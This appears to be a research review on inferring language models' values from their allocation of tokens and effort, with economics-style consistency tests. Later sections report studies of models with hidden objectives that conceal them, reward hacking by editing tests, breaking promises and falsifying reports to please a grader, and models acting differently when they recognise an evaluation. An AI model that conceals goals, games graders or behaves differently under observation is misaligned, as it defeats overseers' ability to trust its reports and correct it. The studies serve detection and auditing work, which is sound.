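Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't write better essays for outcomes they ranked highly. They had first repeated the utility fits with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% in every case, so the rankings were reproducible. The essays didn't improve when the difference in utility was larger or when the models could reason before writing.

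The two results are compatible if the utilities describe how a model answers questions about preferences, and something else determines how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Utilities may therefore best predict decisions that resemble the original questions.

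*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested this with three games. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each played against a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. Players contributed to a shared fund in one game, paid to prevent a possible loss in another, and drew on a resource that could run out in the third. Their choices affected each player's earnings and a separate environmental score.

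The researchers inferred how much weight a model gave to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated how far it departed from optimal play through short-sightedness, a habit of repeating moves, or random errors. In their formula, the probability of an action rises with β times its value, where β measures how precisely the model chooses. Doubling all the weights and halving β gives the same predictions, which is a simple case of the confusion between reward and rationality. They therefore fixed the total size of the weights. They also assumed in advance that far-sighted and nearly optimal play was more likely, the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

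For comparison, the same models answered 15 sets of questions about sharing money and protecting the environment. Ten were established tests, and the researchers designed the other five. In their answers, the models weighted their partner's earnings about as heavily as their own. In every game, the weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero, and the environment also mattered much less. Predictions based on the questionnaires consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves, but weights and error rates fitted in one game helped to predict play in the others.

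Abels and colleagues then gave the models 24 sets of instructions on what to care about and compared the inferred weights with 23 known targets. The correlations were 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 for the questionnaires. Extreme instructions were easy to recognise, but moderate ones were not. In the games, target weights of 1/3 and 1/2 on earnings gave average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48.

When the model was instructed to care only about the environment, the weight was 0.98 in the loss-prevention game but 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The model may have followed the instruction less closely in the shared-resource game, or its moves there may have revealed less about its priorities, since restraint can protect a player's own earnings as well as the resource. Scenarios in which protecting the resource costs the player money would help to separate the two explanations.

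## Carrying out the inference and checking the result

Abels and colleagues could check their inferred weights because they had written the models' instructions themselves. An analyst studying an unfamiliar model has no known instructions to compare against, so the procedure has to include its own checks. The analyst names a resource, shows that it is scarce, measures what using it achieves, and varies the conditions. The analyst then computes every objective that fits, reports the range, predicts new allocations, and finally intervenes. The analyst may find a reason to stop at any of these steps.

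### From a resource to a range of values

Counting only output tokens, the obvious measure for a reasoning model, can understate an agent's resource use. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) notes that coding agents use far more input tokens than output tokens, so an agent that reads twenty files and writes a short answer has used many tokens despite its low output count. If two reasonable units rank the tasks differently, and no evidence shows which one the agent tries to conserve, the analyst should stop here.

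Next, the analyst raises the limit on the resource and sees whether the allocation changes. If it doesn't, the limit probably isn't binding, and the allocation reveals no trade-off. The tasks must also share the limit. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reached a cap of 8,192 tokens on 298 of 300 tasks, and a cap of 4,096 on 299. The cap was binding on almost every task, but it applied to each task separately, so tokens left unused on one couldn't be used on another. The model's nearly equal token use is therefore no evidence that it valued the tasks equally.

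Suppose an agent pays for its own compute and can answer a question with low, medium or high effort. These cost 1, 3 and 8 cents and give a 60%, 75% and 80% chance of a correct answer. Medium effort costs 2 cents more than low and adds 15 percentage points, so the agent gains from it only if a correct answer is worth more than 2/0.15 = 13.3 cents. High effort costs another 5 cents and adds 5 points, so the agent gains from it only if a correct answer is worth more than 5/0.05 = 100 cents. An agent that chooses medium effort therefore values a correct answer at between 13.3 and 100 cents.

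The analyst has to measure these success rates for each kind of task. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of mixed reasoning problems, reports that token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model, so an analyst who skipped this step would mistake hard questions for valued ones. If the observed gain from medium to high effort is 5 percentage points, the analyst needs about 530 runs at each setting to show with 95% confidence that high effort is better at all. With fewer runs, the true gain could still be zero, and the agent's choice of medium effort would put no upper limit on how much it values a correct answer.

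One choice gives a wide range, so the analyst varies the price of compute and keeps only the values that fit every choice.

| Price of compute | Effort chosen | Value of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Medium | 13.3 to 100 cents |
| Doubled | Medium | 26.7 to 200 cents |
| Quadrupled | Low | At most 53.3 cents |
| All three together | | 26.7 to 53.3 cents |

In a real experiment, the analyst has to confirm that each change had its intended effect. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a set of moral dilemmas at every effort setting. The model never produced visible reasoning at the two lowest settings, and did so on only 21.8% of prompts at the highest. A count of the tokens used is therefore a better measure of effort than the name of the setting.

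At least one of the variations should change the stakes in a way the agent ought to care about. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), models decided how to divide work between people and AI. In an exploratory analysis of ten reasoning models, nine used relatively fewer tokens when the stakes were high. Mechanically inferring values from token use would imply that these models cared less about the more important decisions. If higher stakes don't increase the agent's resource use even where more thinking would help, its allocation doesn't follow value, and the analyst should stop the inference.

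There may also be no value that fits all of the agent's choices. If the agent had chosen high effort at the quadrupled price, it would have to value a correct answer at more than 400 cents, which contradicts its choice at the original price. The agent may have misjudged its chances, made a mistake or followed a habit. The analyst can revise the model to allow for this, but should test the revised model on new data, because a model with enough extra terms can fit any data.

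If the set isn't empty, the analyst should report the whole range, 26.7 to 53.3 cents. The range also helps in choosing the next experiment. At triple the original price, medium effort is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than 40 cents, so values in the range below 40 cents predict low effort and values above it predict medium. More variation is useful as long as the remaining values predict different choices and those differences matter for the analyst's purpose.

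### Prediction and intervention

A good prediction follows from every value in the range and conflicts with a simpler explanation. The three choices in the table also fit an agent that ignores value and uses low effort whenever compute is expensive. To tell the two apart, the analyst can raise the price to five times the original and switch to tasks where medium effort raises the chance of success from 40% to 80% and high effort adds nothing. Medium effort is then worth its price if a correct answer is worth more than 10/0.4 = 25 cents. This holds for every value in the range, so they all predict medium effort, while the simpler rule predicts low effort.

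The analyst can change the supposed cause directly by offering a bonus to make a correct answer worth more to the agent, and raising it until the agent switches from low to medium effort. At the quadrupled price, the agent should switch once a correct answer is worth 53.3 cents to it. If it switches when the bonus reaches 15 cents, its own value for a correct answer is 38.3 cents, assuming it values the bonus at face value. If it never switches, either it doesn't care about the bonus or its choice of effort didn't depend on value.

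An analyst with access to the agent's internals can also intervene on them. If the mining robot stores prices of 4, 8 and 16 for its three locations and uses them to plan, lowering the corridor's price from 8 to 1 should make the robot wait at the base.

### How many random choices would pass

A system can also look rational by luck. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring how demanding a test is by how often random choices would fail it.

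The buyer with $10 shows how weak a test with two budgets can be. Apples cost $1 and pears $2 in the first budget, and the prices are reversed in the second. The buyer contradicts itself only if each basket was affordable when it chose the other. The first basket can contain between 0 and 5 pears, and it is affordable at the second prices only if it has at least 3.33. A buyer who picks a point on the budget line at random chooses such a basket a third of the time. The same is true of the second budget by symmetry, so a random buyer contradicts itself with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%, and looks rational the other 89% of the time.

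The consistency score in the earlier example of this buyer is Sydney Afriat's efficiency index, the largest share of the budget that leaves no contradiction. Researchers often accept an index of 0.95 or 0.90 to allow for small mistakes, but then more random choices also pass the test. In *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) calculated how random choices would have fared in two experiments, one on sharing money and one on gambles. The table compares their results with the two-budget example.

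| Share that passes | No contradiction | Index of at least 0.95 | Index of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two budgets, random choices | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Sharing money, random choices | 25% | 41% | 54% |
| Sharing money, real subjects | 91% | 98% | 99% |
| Gambles, random choices | 9% | 20% | 32% |
| Gambles, real subjects | 56% | 86% | 93% |

Subjects in the gambles experiment contradicted themselves more often than those who shared money. But the gambles experiment is the more demanding test, because only 20% of random choosers would reach an index of 0.95, so that score is better evidence there.

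Budgets have to cross for a contradiction to be possible. Suppose an agent divides 600 tokens between two tasks and later divides 900 between the same tasks. The first split was still available the second time, but the second split was not available the first time, so the two choices cannot be inconsistent. Changing the total can still test a specific theory of the returns to thinking, but not whether the agent maximises anything. To make the budgets cross, the experimenter could give the agent 10 credits and charge 1 credit per thousand tokens on one task and 2 on the other, then swap the rates.

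Uniformly random choice is also a weak benchmark, so Andreoni and colleagues draw their random choices from those that subjects actually made. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, go further and reverse the burden of proof by assuming that a consumer behaves randomly until the data show otherwise.

Neither approach rules out habit. An agent that always spends 70% of its credits on the first task in the list would pass all of these tests, because an agent with logarithmic returns would also choose constant shares. The experimenter has to shuffle the tasks to see whether the 70% follows the task or its position.

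### Reading the efficiency index

The buyer who chose 2 apples and 4 pears, then 4 apples and 2 pears, had an index of 0.8. Many researchers would say that this buyer wasted 20% of its money. Echenique (2021) objects in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* that waste implies a goal the buyer could have reached more cheaply, but no utility function fits these choices. In one of Echenique's examples, the index is also 0.8, but buying each basket at the other's prices would have saved 35%.

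The index can also rank agents badly. Echenique describes one consumer who follows the same preference in nine periods out of ten and another who alternates between two opposite preferences. Both get an index of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst contradiction, not on how many there are. An analyst should therefore also report the number of contradictions.

Even an index of 1 doesn't guarantee consistency, as Murphy and Banerjee (2015) show in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*. Suppose the buyer's first basket is 3.33 apples and 3.33 pears, where the two budget lines cross, and the second is still 4 apples and 2 pears. The second basket would have cost only $8 at the first prices, and the first would have cost exactly $10 at the second, so the choices contradict each other. But the index is still 1, because shrinking the budgets by any amount, however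 small, puts the first basket out of reach at the second prices and removes the contradiction.

### Models with planted goals

A method that passes all these checks could still recover the wrong goal. Researchers can test for this by training a goal into a model, called a model organism in AI research, and seeing whether the method recovers it. Zhao and colleagues tested invFBA in a similar way, using fluxes they had simulated.

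*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known exercise of this kind, in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise and repeat the training with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

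In the replication, researchers first trained the model on documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as favoring movie recommendations, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited five biases left out of the second stage. This matters for validation because a model that had only learned a list of habits would not be expected to exploit those five.

Marks and colleagues found information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when they had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. They also used sparse autoencoders to look for relevant features in the model's activations. In the replication, both prompting methods failed once the model had learned to conceal its goal, but one feature was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents about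 the biases. That feature also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers weren't sure that finding it would have led an auditor to the goal. None of these techniques measured how the model divided its resources.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, in which a second model wrote many opening passages for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations generally helped less. Here too, the evidence came from what the models wrote and how they represented it internally, not from how they allocated their resources.

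Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, but it helped much less with models that had learned it from example conversations. A method that works on one kind of planted goal may therefore fail on goals that arise in ordinary training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a valid test model must also keep its general abilities, which most earlier studies had not fully checked.

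Validation also needs models without a planted goal. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested ways to distinguish lies about a hidden goal from honest answers in eight models. A simple classifier trained on activations had a median score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models' own reports scored the same. Self-report did well on this test, but it can also produce false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which falsely confessed on four, even affirming that it had a hidden objective. An analyst who infers a value from a model's allocation should likewise run the method on a model without that value to check whether it finds one anyway.

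### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A model whose goal is to please its grader, the program that scores it in training, behaves just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two goals by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

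The contrast between two authorities was necessary. In an earlier version, Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about only one at a time. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style, so it looked as if it cared about EU law.

Højmark and colleagues validated the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. They attribute this to incomplete training, though the training had moved the model in the right direction. A trained goal can be used to check the method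 only if the training worked, so this version provides little validation.

A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style choice, reversing the preferences had an average effect of 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the effect rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had also judged that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

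Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader on coding style, while their choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed little. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

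| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late model's choices mostly matched what the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report. The absolute rates are less informative, since both early copies broke the promise much less often than the same model had before it read the documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. A small difference would also be hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

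The evidence was again the models' actions and code, not their use of resources. But the design would suit a study of allocation. An experimenter could teach two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which of two questions the grader rewards, then compare how they divide a token budget.

### Effort as evidence of a shortcut

One study with a planted shortcut did use effort as evidence. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a loophole. In one version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the answer checker accepted any negative number. The models learned to exploit these loopholes while still writing plausible solutions.

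TRACE cuts off a model's reasoning at various points and makes it answer immediately. A model that is solving the problem usually needs most of its reasoning to get the reward, but a model that has found the loophole can get it almost at once. In one test on mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1 on a measure that combines the share of cheats a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating scored about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1.

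The length of the reasoning didn't reveal the cheating. Inferring values from token counts can therefore be misleading, because a model can write a long solution that contributes nothing to its answer. Cutting the reasoning short shows how much of it the model needed, but an easy problem also needs little reasoning, so the researchers had to compare each score with that of the model before training. TRACE also detects only that the model took a shortcut, not how much it values one outcome relative to another. A closer test of the method in this report would build a known exchange rate into a model, for example by training it with a known reward for each kind of answer and a known penalty per token, and then try to recover that rate from how many tokens it uses.

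### Allocation under observation

Even a validated method can fail if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues added a note telling models that they were being evaluated. The note greatly reduced how much the models' own values influenced their answers. For Claude Opus 4.7 the bias almost disappeared, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it reversed. An analyst whose prompts looked like a test might have concluded that Opus 4.7 had no preference.

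Telling a model that it has an audience can also change how much it writes. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. The messages were longer when the prompt described an audience of university researchers who weren't monitoring the debate. When the prompt described active monitoring, the vocabulary became more varied but the messages didn't get longer. Someone who treated length as a sign of value would conclude that the agents cared more about the question when the researchers were their audience. The experiment covers only one model and one topic.

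Other studies find little or no effect. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the share that acknowledged using a hint by only 1.1 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) made models more or less aware of being tested by changing their activations, and found that the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task. An analyst therefore can't apply a standard correction for observation and has to measure its effect in each experiment.

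A direct way to do this is to run the experiment with and without a notice that someone will analyse the model's token use. In the earlier example of two questions with different beneficiaries, swapping the beneficiaries moved 92 tokens, which implied that the model valued one twice as much as the other. If the notice reduced the shift to 20 tokens, the same formula would give a ratio of only 1.16. The swap cancels only those effects of observation that are the same for both beneficiaries, so a tendency to hide favouritism would still distort the ratio.

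If the notice makes no difference, the model may have recognised the test both times, and its reasoning may not show this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without being asked in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

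Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to leave any mention of the evaluation out of its reasoning. The sign gave them a known label for each prompt. They tried to predict it from the model's activations with ten simple classifiers, 22 measures based on the words that the activations favoured, and a language model trained to interpret activations. None of these methods predicted the sign reliably, although the model relied on conspicuous cues that should have made the task easier.

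Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into models partly to avoid this problem. When they instead put a conflict between grader and user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 in one case treated it as a test and sided with the user. They suggest using the same training method to study other tendencies that models might hide during a test. To study allocation, researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that developers analyse its token use, and another to believe that developers never look at it. But Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognise an implanted belief and suppress the behaviour that would reveal their preferences.
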